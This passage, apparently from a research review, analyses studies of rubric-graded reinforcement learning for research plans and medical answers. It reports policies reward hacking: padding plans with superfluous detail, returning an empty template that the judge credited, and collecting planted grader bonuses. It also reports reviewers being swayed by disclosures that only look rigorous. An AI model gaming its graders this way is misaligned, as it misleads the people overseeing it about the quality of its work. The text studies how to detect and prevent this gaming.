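Claude-4-Sonnet was also the held-out grader. During training, the team had it score plans for a separate set of goals, using the same rubrics and guidelines. The training grader's score rose throughout. Claude's score rose with it until about step 120, after which the two diverged. On specificity alone, they diverged after about step 140.

Goel and colleagues read plans from different stages of training and found more superfluous details in the later ones. They suggested that these details "may be fooling" the training grader. They sensibly used the checkpoint from step 100 for their main results, so the experts only saw plans from before the split. Nobody knows whether the experts would have rated later plans below those from step 100, or below those of the original model.

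On cost and effort, the training grader scored the plans as more efficient as training went on, while Claude scored them as less efficient. The experts' low feasibility ratings suggest that Claude was right. Those ratings come from step 100, so the policy had already over-optimised this guideline by then. The overall held-out score was still rising, so a developer who watched only that score would have missed the problem.

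Claude was a weaker check on other matters. The team compared several model judges with the majority of the experts using Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-5-Thinking agreed with the experts on which plan was better overall 75% of the time (κ = 0.44), while Claude agreed 50% of the time (κ = 0.08). Claude's κ for soundness was 0.05.

Claude's assessment also depended on whether it scored plans with rubrics or compared them whole. With rubrics, it found that the model trained on medical papers met 43.5% of the items on medical goals, up from 38.8% for the original model. When it compared whole plans for the same kind of goal, it preferred the trained model's in only 28.5% of cases. For the preprints, the rubric score rose from 24.1% to 27.9%, and the preference rate was 29.3%. At least for this judge, a plan could meet more criteria and still be worse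 overall. The split near step 120 is good evidence that the policy was exploiting something specific to its training grader, but much weaker evidence of when the designs stopped getting sounder.

The gains on the final tests held up across judges. A jury of Claude, GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini-2.5-Pro scored the trained models 12% to 22% higher than the original in relative terms. In machine learning, the score rose from about 26% to 31% of rubric items. Training on medical goals also raised scores on machine-learning goals by 15%. The models may have learned a general skill in planning research, or general habits that these judges reward in any field.

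### What if the grader only asks whether the plan addresses an item?

In one ablation, the team removed the seven guidelines, so the grader credited an item whenever the plan addressed it. They ran this on a smaller model, Qwen-3-4B, and used Claude as the held-out grader.

| Version of the 4-billion-parameter model | Rubric items satisfied |
|---|---|
| Before training | 12.0% |
| Imitation of the summarised solutions | 3.4% |
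| Credit for addressing an item, no guidelines | 19.8% |
| Guidelines only, no goal-specific items | 20.9% |
| Full method, with a penalty for moving away from the original model | 23.3% |
| Full method, without that penalty | 29.7% |

Removing the guidelines lowered the score by 9.9 points compared with the full method without the penalty, but by only 3.5 points compared with the full method with it. Goel and colleagues don't state which setting the run without guidelines used. The larger figure is more likely, because the same set of results includes a run without data filtering that scored 28.8%, and the paper describes filtering as a minor improvement. That description fits only if the baseline is 29.7%, the score without the penalty.

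The test also favours the full method, because Claude graded with the seven guidelines and the reduced version had never trained on them. To check, the team had model judges compare whole plans without a rubric. The judges chose the full method's plan in 69% of cases overall and 90% on soundness, but only 29% on feasibility. So training with a grader that looks for flaws does seem to produce better plans than training with one that only checks whether the right things are mentioned. Even the second kind of training improved on the untrained model, though, and naming the right things may be a first step towards doing them.

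The model trained to imitate the summarised solutions did worst. It copied their style, down to the same first word, but failed to meet requirements stated in the goal. Evidently, a model can learn to write plans that look like research even when it isn't trained to please a grader.

Removing the penalty for moving away from the original model raised the held-out score by 6.4 points. The team read the plans to check for reward hacking and found more specific details and fewer unsupported claims. The drop in unsupported claims is encouraging, but the extra detail is harder to interpret because it was also the warning sign in the larger model's later plans.

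### The judge that supplied the missing idea

*Debate as Reward* used a simpler signal. A 14-billion-parameter model read a research question and proposed a method. A judge compared the proposal with the abstract of a published paper that answered the question, and gave a reward of 1 if the core methods matched and 0 if they didn't. The team chose this approach because language models are better at detecting similarity than novelty.

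They tried more than fifty prompting strategies for the judge and found many kinds of reward hacking. Some proposals were excessively long, some were specific but irrelevant, and others were so vague that they could match almost anything. Changing the judge's method brought new problems. Partial compliance could satisfy a judge that required a proposal to cover at least 80% of a list of methodological elements, and a judge that imitated a conference review led to manipulated claims of novelty.

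In one case, the model stopped proposing ideas and returned an unfilled template, with text like "... your answer here ..." where the idea should have been. The judge had the question and the published abstract, so it filled in the missing idea in its own reasoning, found that this matched the abstract and gave a reward of 1.

The average reward stayed near zero for about six passes through the training data, then rose sharply and was close to 1 by the eleventh. This is easy to explain if real ideas almost never earn a reward. If one output in a group of eight is an empty template with a reward of 1 and the other seven are real attempts with 0, the template is 0.875 above the group's mean and each real attempt is 0.125 below it. *Debate as Reward* says the model produced the placeholders "intentionally", but a few accidental templates would have been enough to start the rise. The team discovered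 the problem by reading outputs that had earned full reward, then changed the judge. Its final prompts include an instruction not to invent an idea if it finds only a placeholder.

A problem that is milder than an empty template and harder to spot could affect any grader that has the answer. If a plan only states that it controls for some factor, a grader with the published design may fill in a workable procedure and credit the plan for it. Goel and colleagues gave their grader a summary of the published solution, and their prompt warned it not to be misled by a plan's claims about itself. Removing the summary made the trained model slightly worse, so the summary helped on balance. They didn't test how often the grader filled gaps this way.

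### Perfect precision on 177 cases

*Debate as Reward* chose its judge by testing candidates on 177 ideas from its training runs, including some that had exploited earlier judges. Seven experts labeled whether each idea matched its abstract. The comparison focused on precision, the share of rewarded ideas that actually matched, because a policy can learn to exploit false rewards. A single call to one model had a precision of 0.85. The final judge, in which two "analysts" debate and an "evaluator" decides, had a precision of 1.00 in all five runs.

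Readers can estimate how many cases these figures are based on from the reported accuracy and recall (the share of real matches that the judge rewards).

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Matches rewarded, of about 56 | Non-matches rewarded, of about 121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 0.85 | 0.49 | 27 | 5 |
| Two analysts and an evaluator | 1.00 | 0.30 | 17 | 0 |

The only improvement was about five fewer false rewards, while the final judge rejected ten more genuine matches and its overall accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.78. The team accepted this trade because it considered a missed reward less harmful than a false one, which is reasonable for this kind of training. But 17 correct rewards is a small sample. A judge with a true precision of 84% would still get all 17 right about 5% of the time, and repeating the test on the same ideas adds little information about how the judge would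 do on new ones.

The team also tested every change to the judge on this set during development and chose the final version largely for its precision there. If fifty candidate judges each wrongly accepted 2% of non-matches, any one of them would have about a 9% chance of making no mistakes on 121 cases. If their errors were also independent, at least one of the fifty would almost certainly make no mistakes. Real candidates share many of their errors, so this calculation overstates the problem. Still, the versions with two, four and six analysts all had perfect precision, while the version with three had 0.962. That is a difference of about one idea, which looks more like chance than an effect of the number of analysts.

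A fixed set also can't include exploits that a model hasn't found yet. Labeling a fresh sample of rewarded ideas from the final training run would be a better test, but *Debate as Reward* reports precision only on the original 177.

Even a perfect score would be little evidence of good experimental design. The judge was told to ignore datasets, metrics and evaluation set-ups, and the policy was told to leave out evaluation methods, so whether a comparison was sound or confounded could not affect the reward. A good idea that differed from the published one would normally have earned no reward.

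On 30 open questions from doctoral students, human experts rated the trained model's ideas higher than the original model's for novelty (3.43 out of 5 versus 2.83) and expected effectiveness (3.38 versus 2.93), but slightly lower for feasibility (3.13 versus 3.29). However, the trained model wrote ten ideas per question and picked the one it rated most novel, while the original model had no selection step. The team did this to match the computing budgets of the multi-step agents in the same comparison, but it means the scores reflect both training and selection. Training probably contributed, since a model judge also rated single ideas from the trained model as more novel.

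### What neither study measured

Neither team carried out any of the proposed research. Goel and colleagues consider expert preference a useful proxy when a system is meant to assist human researchers.

The two studies also didn't track whether specific inferential weaknesses, such as a confounded comparison or a metric that doesn't fit the claim, persisted as the language of rigour increased. They could have done this without running any experiments. The experts compared whole plans from a single checkpoint, and the training curves show how graders marked the plans, without an independent count of the plans' faults.

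The closest measure to such a count is the guideline on overlooked flaws, which the plans violated less often as training went on. How much this decrease means depends on whether the graders could find the flaws. For machine-learning plans, the three frontier models agreed fairly well on whether a plan covered everything in a rubric item (κ between 0.57 and 0.59), but they agreed less on whether it contained an overlooked flaw (κ between 0.25 and 0.28).

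## Does the fault lie with the grader or with the rubric?

An unsound plan can earn a high score in two ways. The grader may credit the plan with something it doesn't do, or the plan may satisfy every item on a rubric that leaves out something important. In the earlier example, a training method came with extra data. If the rubric requires the arms to differ only in the training method, a grader that ticks that item has made a mistake that a better grader might avoid. If the rubric has no such item, even a perfect grader will pass the plan.

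In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues reported experiments that tested these causes separately and found that both the grader and the rubric were at fault. A stronger grader gave much less undeserved credit, but judges working without the rubric still preferred the untrained model's answers to those of the model trained with that grader. The tasks were medical and science questions, so this is indirect evidence about research proposals. *PaperGym* adds some evidence from research plans.

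### Four training runs and a panel of judges

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on about 19,800 science questions. For each set, they trained it once with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, keeping all other settings the same. A panel of three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), which had no influence on training, then marked the same answers against the same rubrics. The marks were also combined in the same way, so any difference between the training score and the panel's score comes from the grader.

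The team chose the two graders by testing several candidates on the untrained model's answers. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and in about four fifths of its disagreements in science, it gave credit that the panel refused.

The worst candidate, Qwen3-30B-A3B, gave credit that the panel's majority denied on 37% of all medical criteria. Goel and colleagues graded research plans with a model of the same family and size, though their stricter prompt probably reduced such errors.

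### The exploitation rate

Every 25 training steps, the policy answered the same 300 test questions in its domain. Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training grader credited at that checkpoint but had not credited at the previous one. They then calculated the share of this new credit that all three panel members rejected:

exploitation rate = Σ (w × N × J) / Σ (w × N)

Here w is the weight of a criterion, N is 1 if the credit is new, and J is 1 if the whole panel rejects it.

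| Training grader | Domain | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Medicine | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The panel rejected about two thirds of the new credit by the end of the medical run with the weak grader. The team repeated this run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The panel gave these larger policies higher scores, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

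A rising rate of undeserved credits doesn't by itself show that the policy was exploiting the grader more. Suppose the policy earns 100 new credits per checkpoint early in training, 39 of them undeserved. If it then starts to run out of real improvements, so that deserved credits drop from 61 to 21 while undeserved credits stay at 39, the rate rises to 65%. Some new credits are also noise, because the answers change a little between checkpoints and the grader may mark similar answers differently.

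The scores are clearer evidence. In medicine, when the model was trained with the weak grader, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36, while the training grader's score kept rising almost to the end. So training with the weak grader improved the model by the panel's standard, and most of the gain lasted. The result was similar on HealthBench, a separate test with rubrics written by physicians, where the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. With the strong grader, the HealthBench score finished at 0.316.

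It is less clear that the strong grader was wrong whenever the panel unanimously rejected credit it had given, because it agreed with human experts about as well as the panel members did. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the models with medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria per domain, using macro-F1, which weights passes and fails equally. Panel members scored between 79 and 81, and the strong grader scored 80. The weak grader scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science.

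The team treats the exploitation rate as a lower bound because it counts only unanimous rejections. This is reasonable if the three judges rarely make the same mistake. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared three frontier models from the same companies as the judges with human labels on research reports, and found that the models' errors overlapped by only 16% on average. But in Mahmoud and colleagues' own check, the panel's consensus agreed with the experts no better than its individual members did, which suggests that the judges often disagree with experts in the same cases.

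### Three ways to get undeserved credit

The four runs produced 53,447 credits that the whole panel rejected. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the explanations from the grader and the panel, then wrote one sentence on what had gone wrong. A smaller model sorted these sentences into three groups of similar size. The examples in the table are invented to show how each error could occur when a grader reviews a proposal.

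| Error | Share | Criterion | What the plan contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader credits a compound criterion when only part of it holds | 36% | Randomises participants and blinds the people who assess the outcome | A detailed randomisation procedure and no mention of blinding |
| The grader assumes something that the text leaves unstated | 35% | Gives both methods the same tuning budget | A promise to compare the methods "fairly, under standard settings" |
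| The grader accepts something on a related topic | 29% | Rules out differences in training data between the arms | A control for model size |

Graders made the first error despite a prompt instruction to credit a criterion only if every part of it held. The second error resembles what happened in *Debate as Reward*, where the judge supplied the idea missing from an empty template. The third error would let a decorative control earn credit, because both the plan and the criterion involve controlling for something.

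The weak grader gave about seven times as much undeserved credit as the strong one, but the mix of errors was nearly the same for both graders, in both domains and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect basic limits of grading against a rubric. They may be right, but GPT-5.4 wrote all the explanations of the errors, using a prompt that presupposed the grader was wrong and banned any mention of the subject matter. This could have made different errors look alike.

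In an independent study with human labels for 2,458 criteria, Peng and colleagues also found that models often accept partial evidence as full satisfaction. They had removed criteria that combine several independent conditions, so splitting compound criteria probably wouldn't eliminate this error. The other common mistake was adding a requirement that the criterion doesn't contain. An agent trained against a grader that does this might learn to include features that nobody asked for.

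Peng and colleagues also show that newer models still have the problem. On research reports, GPT-5.4 had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on met and unmet criteria) of 91.4%, and GPT-OSS-120B had 88.9%. Both did worst on criteria about reasoning and conditions (86.4% and 84.6%), which probably include criteria about whether a design is sound. Telling the grader to be strict lowered accuracy on the reports for four of the six models they tried.

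### A grader with one known flaw

GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B differ in many ways, so swapping them doesn't reveal which weakness the policy exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted a single known flaw instead. They added a bonus of 0.5 to an ordinary rubric score whenever the answer had a particular feature, such as certain words, self-praise, a fixed format or a phrase of blessing. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO on the combined reward and tracked the ordinary score separately.

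In six of eight runs, the model learned to collect the bonus. The combined reward kept climbing while the ordinary score stalled or fell. On a test of instruction following, the untrained model scored 31.7%, the model trained without a planted flaw scored 33.3%, and the models that had learned to exploit one scored between 23.7% and 27.3%. In this case, training against a flawed grader was worse than no training. The bonus was large compared with the flaws a real grader is likely to have, and the "ordinary" score also came from a language model. But only the planted flaw differed between runs, so the experiment is good evidence that a flaw in the grader can cause the reward and the ordinary score to diverge.

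The models began exploiting some flaws much sooner than others. Wang and colleagues used an odds ratio to measure how strongly each feature was associated with success at the task in the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means that successful answers have the feature more often than unsuccessful ones. On the instruction-following data, the ratio was 1.09 for the favoured words, 0.86 for the format and 0.53 for self-praise. Exploitation began in the same order, at steps 116, 301 and 478. The pattern comes from only a handful of runs, but it makes sense, because training on the task also reinforces features that tend to come with good answers.

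The features of a research proposal that reviewers initially have good reason to trust, such as a power analysis, may be the first to stop being reliable signs of quality.

### The self-internalisation gap

The exploitation rate is expensive to measure, since three frontier models have to mark every criterion at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a measure that needs only the policy and the rubric. This self-internalisation gap compares how the policy writes with and without the rubric in view:

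1. Put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to each test question.
2. Calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to these answers with the rubric in view.
3. Calculate the same average for the same answers without the rubric.
4. Subtract the result of step 2 from the result of step 3.

Suppose the averages are −0.5 with the rubric and −1.2 without it. The gap is −0.7, so a typical token is about half as likely without the rubric (e^−0.7 ≈ 0.5). If training brings the gap to −0.4, a typical token is about two thirds as likely. The policy has then moved closer to writing without the rubric what it would write with it.

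Answers written with access to the rubric make a useful target because they are much better by the panel's standard. In the medical run with the weak grader, they scored about 0.81, while the policy never got above 0.38 without the rubric. Even the untrained model scored 0.75 when it could see the rubric.

In all four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97. It came closest to zero within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The weak grader's own score kept rising until about the end of training, so a developer who watched only that score would have had no reason to stop training. The gap can therefore be used to detect when a policy has stopped learning to meet the criteria and started to exploit the grader.

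The gap can't show what the rubric leaves out, because answers written with the rubric in view have the same omissions. It kept closing until the end of the strong grader's medical run, the run in which judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model. The gap could also mislead on research plans if the policy can't write an unconfounded comparison even when the rubric explicitly requires one. A closing gap would then only mean that the policy's plans are getting closer to the flawed ones it writes with the rubric in view. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test the measure on plans.

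### What judges preferred without the rubric

For the strong grader's medical run, the panel compared the trained model's answers with the untrained model's on 500 questions. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they rated the answers without it.

The two sets of verdicts can be cross-tabulated for the 432 questions without a tie:

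| | Judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model | Judges without the rubric preferred the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Judges with the rubric preferred the untrained model | 51 | 8 |
| Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model | 304 | 69 |

Without the rubric, the judges chose the untrained model's answer 82% of the time when the rubric favoured the trained model, and 86% of the time when it favoured the untrained one. So the rubric's winner barely helped predict which answer the same three judge models would prefer without it.

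The ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, suggest why. Completeness rose from 4.6 to 5.6, but conciseness fell from 5.7 to 2.8, relevance from 5.9 to 4.8 and factual correctness from 4.9 to 4.0. The overall rating fell from 4.9 to 3.9. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

However, the judges without the rubric also had standards to apply. They were instructed to treat conciseness as one of five dimensions, to pay special attention to false claims, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The two models' answers differed in much this way. These standards are sensible for medical advice, but a different prompt might have produced a smaller majority for the untrained model. Experts could settle which answers were better, but this comparison used only model judges.

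The grader's quality also affected these ratings. Across the four runs, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science with the weak grader, but by only 0.95 and 0.31 with the strong one. A developer who sees quality fall during rubric training should therefore check the grader before blaming the rubric alone.

The decline isn't inevitable either, since experts mostly preferred the plans written by the model that Goel and colleagues trained. That model had a tighter length limit than the medical policy, which could write up to 2,000 tokens, but the studies differ in too many other ways to show whether the limit mattered.

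### The imbalance between presence and absence

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics reward inclusion too heavily. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 medical questions. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence-based criteria carried 8.6%. The rest fitted neither class.

| What the criterion requires | Class | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
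|---|---|---|---|---|
| A safety disclaimer | Presence | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | Presence | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| A list of items | Presence | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| A specific statement | Presence | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A style or format | Presence | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| No incorrect claims | Absence | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| No forbidden content | Absence | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

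The largest gain was on disclaimer criteria, which a model can satisfy by adding nearly the same sentence to every answer. This fits the expectation that a policy learns reusable passages first. Absence-based criteria overall fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

The 90% figure probably overstates how much of the score a model could earn with filler. More than half of the presence-based weight is for specific statements that require subject knowledge, such as the claim that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy.

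For research plans, whether a criterion is based on presence or absence matters less than how specific it is. Stating in a plan that both arms will train on the same data makes the design sound in that respect, provided the rest of the plan is consistent with it, whereas stating a medical claim doesn't make it true. "Includes a control" and "gives both arms the same training data" are both presence-based criteria. The confounded study in the earlier example already meets the first, but meeting the second would fix it. Only a person or model that has thought about what else might differ between the arms in this particular study could write the second.

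The evidence that the imbalance caused the decline is correlational. Among answers to the same question, those that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer (correlation 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20). The share of incorrect claims hardly changed (−0.01), so the model seems to have made more errors mainly because it made more claims. But many things change together during training, and any two that rise will correlate. A proper test, which Mahmoud and colleagues suggest as a next step, would train the same policy with the same grader on rubrics with different weights. It would also need several random seeds for each configuration, and they had the computing budget for only one.

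Their comparison with HealthBench doesn't fill this gap. HealthBench gives absence-based criteria 22.5% of the weight, and the overall rating fell by only 0.24 on its questions. Mahmoud and colleagues describe the smaller effects as consistent with a more balanced rubric. But the policy never trained on the HealthBench rubrics, and the judges who gave the ratings didn't see them either, so their balance can't explain the smaller fall in quality. The questions are a more likely reason, since the answers to them grew by only about two thirds.

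### Criteria that never reach the rubric

A language model can generate an important criterion and still leave it out of the final rubric. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, studied this in due diligence for company mergers, where lawyers check documents for risks before a deal. Their system generated a large pool of candidate criteria from the documents. On four test tasks, the pool covered 87.6% of the expert-written criteria, but the system's 60 top-ranked candidates covered only 34.9%. A different choice of 60 from the same pool would have covered the full 87.6%.

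Candidates ranked higher if they resembled many others in the pool, so a rare but important requirement can rank low, as Karkehabadi and colleagues note. In a pool of criteria for research proposals, a call for a power analysis would probably appear in many versions, while the need to equalise training data in one particular study might appear once. Their test was small and in a different field, and a language model decided which criteria matched, with no human check. Unlike that test, the projects on research plans chose their criteria with the published solution in view, which should help. But if a rubric does omit a requirement, neither a better grader nor a repair such as Yang and colleagues' random dropping of criteria can restore it.

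### Criteria that repeat the question

A criterion is also of little use if the agent can meet it by restating the question. *PaperGym* (September 2026) calls this criterion leakage. A language model read each question with its rubric and decided whether someone could infer each criterion directly from the question alone.

| Rubrics | Criteria inferable from the question |
|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues, machine-learning plans | 31.3% |
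| Goel and colleagues, plans from preprints | 34.1% |
| Three collections of medical and science questions | 11.9% to 19.2% |
| *PaperGym*, training set | 3.7% |

*PaperGym* reduces leakage by drawing the question and the criteria from different parts of a published paper. A model first sorts the paper's content into research goal, background, method and experimental design. It writes the question using only the goal and background, and a reference answer using only the method and experimental design. Another model proposes ten criteria from the question alone and ten from the question and reference answer together. It then merges the two lists, ranks the criteria by their importance to the reference answer and keeps the top ten. If the researchers gave both arms the same data, that decision appears in the experimental design, so it can become a criterion, but the model that writes the question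 has no access to it.

The same language model wrote *PaperGym*'s criteria and judged their leakage, so it may have favoured its own rubrics. This bias alone is unlikely to explain an eightfold difference, but people should check a sample.

A leaked criterion can still be useful. In Goel and colleagues' documentation example, the item on full automation repeated the goal, yet two graders used it to reject a plan. A leaked criterion becomes easy reward only if the grader accepts a restatement of the goal as proof, so the harm depends on both the rubric and the grader. Goel and colleagues' final judges evidently required more than a restatement. They credited the untrained model with about 26% of the machine-learning items, less than the 31% it could have earned by restating the goal to a lenient grader.

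Low leakage has a drawback too. A criterion that nobody could infer from the question may reflect a choice the original researchers happened to make, and a plan with a different but equally sound design would not meet it. *PaperGym*'s instructions warn against trivial details for this reason. Still, the strongest general-purpose models in its tests met fewer than 40% of the criteria on its two benchmarks. This could mean that their plans were weak, or that they were sound but differed from the original researchers' designs.

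### A fall in soundness after reward training

*PaperGym* also reports training a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on these rubrics in two stages. The model first learned to imitate the output it produced when shown the rubric, then trained with GRPO on rubric scores from a 4-billion-parameter grader. Three language models then compared the trained model's plans with the untrained model's on Goel and colleagues' machine-learning goals, without using the rubrics.

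| Share of comparisons won against the untrained model | Before reward training | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Novel insight | 63.2% | 80.0% |
| Goal alignment | 66.0% | 71.1% |
| Expected impact | 73.5% | 71.6% |
| Execution quality | 71.9% | 66.3% |
| Scientific soundness | 72.0% | 62.1% |
| Overall | 73.6% | 68.2% |

The plans still beat the untrained model's on every measure, but their advantage in soundness shrank by ten points. *PaperGym* attributes this to reward hacking, in which the model wrote longer plans to match more rubric items, and to an imbalance in the rubrics, where 64% of the criteria concern the method and only 36% the experiments. So a rubric with very little leakage didn't prevent the problem.

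This evidence is closer to the subject than the medical results, but it doesn't separate the two causes as cleanly. The small grader may have credited experimental details that a better one would have rejected. But when a much stronger model scored plans for the same machine-learning goals against Goel and colleagues' rubrics, the average rose from 6.8% to 8.4% over the same stage of training. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same pattern in medicine, where rubric scores from a strong grader rose while judges without the rubric saw less soundness. This suggests that the rubric is at fault, but one small model and one training run aren't enough to settle the question. A strong grader could mark the plans from each stage against *PaperGym*'s own criteria on experimental design, and experts could look for confounds in the same plans, to show how much of the lost soundness each cause explains.

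## Can reviewers tell a sound design from a flawed one that looks rigorous?

An agent can learn to design sound studies from review scores only if the reviewer can recognise a sound study. Ebadian and colleagues reported in October 2026 on how well language models do this, using the pairs of machine-learning proposals mentioned earlier. One plan in each pair comes from a published paper, and the other is a copy with a planted flaw. Claude Opus 5, one of the two best models they tested, picked the sound plan in 77.9% of pairs, under a scoring rule that would give random guessing 25%. Models did worse when they scored each plan separately, as graders usually do in training.

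### Planting one flaw at a time

Two independently written proposals usually differ in many ways, so even experts may disagree about which is sounder. Ebadian and colleagues avoided this problem by making their own flawed copies. They started with papers that three leading machine-learning conferences had selected for oral or spotlight presentation, and the final pairs come from 981 of these. Language models, mostly Claude Opus 4.6, then built each pair in four steps:

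1. A model lists the facts of one important experiment in the paper, including its conditions, data, tuning, metrics and controls. It marks missing details as unspecified instead of guessing them.
2. The model turns the list into a proposal. Several checkers vote on whether the list matches the paper and whether the proposal matches the list. Another check confirms that the proposal makes sense without the paper.
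3. A model plans a flaw using the list of facts, and only then edits the proposal. Planning first keeps the change methodological instead of stylistic.
4. Further checks confirm that the edit departs from what the paper did, that it changes the experiment someone would run, that a reader could detect the flaw from the proposal alone, and that no odd wording gives it away.

The team discarded any pair that still failed a check after one repair. The sound plan could have flaws, as long as the altered copy was worse.

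The flaws fall into eight categories. The examples below are invented.

| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| Confounded comparison | The new training method also gets more data |
| Blocked mechanism | A method for coping with mislabeled data gets tested only on clean data |
| Measurement mismatch | The claim concerns worst-case reliability, but the metric is average accuracy |
| Unfair comparison | The new method gets 50 tuning runs and the old one gets five |
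| Unmet theoretical prerequisite | The analysis relies on a guarantee for independent samples, but the samples overlap |
| Circular evaluation | The model that wrote the training labels also decides which answers are correct |
| Data leakage | The researchers choose settings by looking at test results |

The eighth category is the degenerate comparison, which reduces to a trivial case. Data leakage is probably the best known of these faults, but it accounts for only 2.8% of the pairs.

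### A pair with leaked test data

The paper describes a practice pair of designs for the people who checked the benchmark. One design tunes its hyperparameters (settings chosen before training a model) directly on the test set. The pair also contains a decoy, a phrase about "following established best practices" that sounds careful but doesn't change the experiment.

Suppose the researchers try 50 settings, all with a true accuracy of 80%, on a test set of 1,000 questions. Each measured accuracy then has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or 1.26 percentage points. The best of 50 independent normal draws is on average 2.25 standard errors above the mean, so the flaw would inflate the winning setting's accuracy by about 2.8 points, to 82.8%. But all the settings answer the same questions, so their errors are correlated. If the correlation is 0.5, the inflation falls to 2.0 points.

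An old method that the researchers run once, without tuning, would average 80%, so the new method would appear two or three points better with no real advantage. In the sound design, the researchers choose the setting on separate data and use the test set only at the end, so the chosen setting would also average 80%.

Both designs describe tuning, a test set and a metric, so both would pass a checklist of those items. A reviewer has to notice which data the tuning uses and ignore the reassuring phrase.

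### Why a model has to be right twice

A model may favour whichever plan it reads first. The team therefore showed each pair in both orders and gave credit only if the model chose the sound plan both times. Guessing at random each time would earn credit on 25% of pairs. A model that always chose the first plan would score zero, although it would be right in half of the individual comparisons.

Opus 5 and another Claude model, Fable 5, got about 78–79% of pairs right in both orders and 86–88% of individual comparisons right. Fable 5 declined to answer for 7.8% of pairs, and its scores include Opus 5's answers for those. The older Opus 4.6 got about 66% of individual comparisons right but 43% of pairs right in both orders, so its verdict depended on the order for nearly half the pairs.

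To find out whether the correct choices were luck, the team had another model compare the reasoning behind each one with a description of the planted flaw.

| Model | Pairs right in only one order | Share of these in which the reasoning named the exact flaw |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 23% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 76% |
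| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 92% |

So the models usually weren't guessing. They found the flaw and explained it correctly when they read the plans in one order, but chose the flawed plan when they read them in the other.

When a model identified the sound plan in only one of the two orders, it was usually the order with the sound plan first. Ebadian and colleagues have no clear explanation, but suspect that reading the flawed plan first distorts how a model judges the sound one. Several models also reasoned for longer and reported less confidence when the sound plan came second, even when they were right in both orders.

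### Mistaking detail for rigour

The team read the models' reasoning from cases where the models had chosen the flawed plan, and identified seven kinds of failure. In three of these kinds, the model relied on a sign of careful work instead of judging the design.

One mistake is to treat specificity or disclosure as rigour. In one pair, the flawed plan used captions that leaked some of the information the method was supposed to work without. The model identified the leak but rated it minor, and chose this plan because it was "explicitly disclosed which is preferable to an unspecified procedure". Disclosing a leak helps readers find it but doesn't stop it from affecting the result.

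Reviewers can also mistake a conventional design for a valid one. One model defended a flawed plan because it followed common practice in its field, and criticised the sound plan as less standard. Common practice may be a reasonable default, but it can be wrong for a particular question.

Models also repeated a flawed plan's own justification as if it were evidence. This is a particular risk when the justification is fairness. Suppose a plan compares a two-step system, which recognises 30 concepts in an image and then predicts one of ten labels from them, with a network that predicts the label directly. To make the comparison fair, the plan limits the direct network to as many parameters as the system's second step, which needs 30 × 10 = 300 weights. But a direct network that takes 512 image features as input needs 5,120 weights even in its simplest form. The limit severely weakens the baseline,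 yet a reviewer who accepts the stated reason will count the limit as a strength of the plan.

Models also made three kinds of reasoning error. They applied sound principles in the wrong place, criticised both plans without working out which fault was decisive, or contradicted themselves. In one pair, the flawed plan left certain failures out of its win rate. A model wrote that this "raises a red flag" when it read the sound plan first, but praised the exclusion for isolating the effect of interest when it read the flawed plan first. Such an exclusion can matter a great deal, since a method that wins 40 of 100 trials, loses 30 and fails to finish 30 has a win rate of 40% if the unfinished trials count and 57% if they don't.

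In the last failure, hallucination, a model relied on a false memory of the published paper instead of the plan it was given.

The paper doesn't report how often each failure occurred, and a model's stated reasons may not be why it chose as it did. But the stated reasons point to a danger for training. An agent can add thresholds, disclosures and references to standard practice to almost any plan, and these reviewers sometimes counted such features in favour of the flawed plan.

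### Telling the model that there is a flaw

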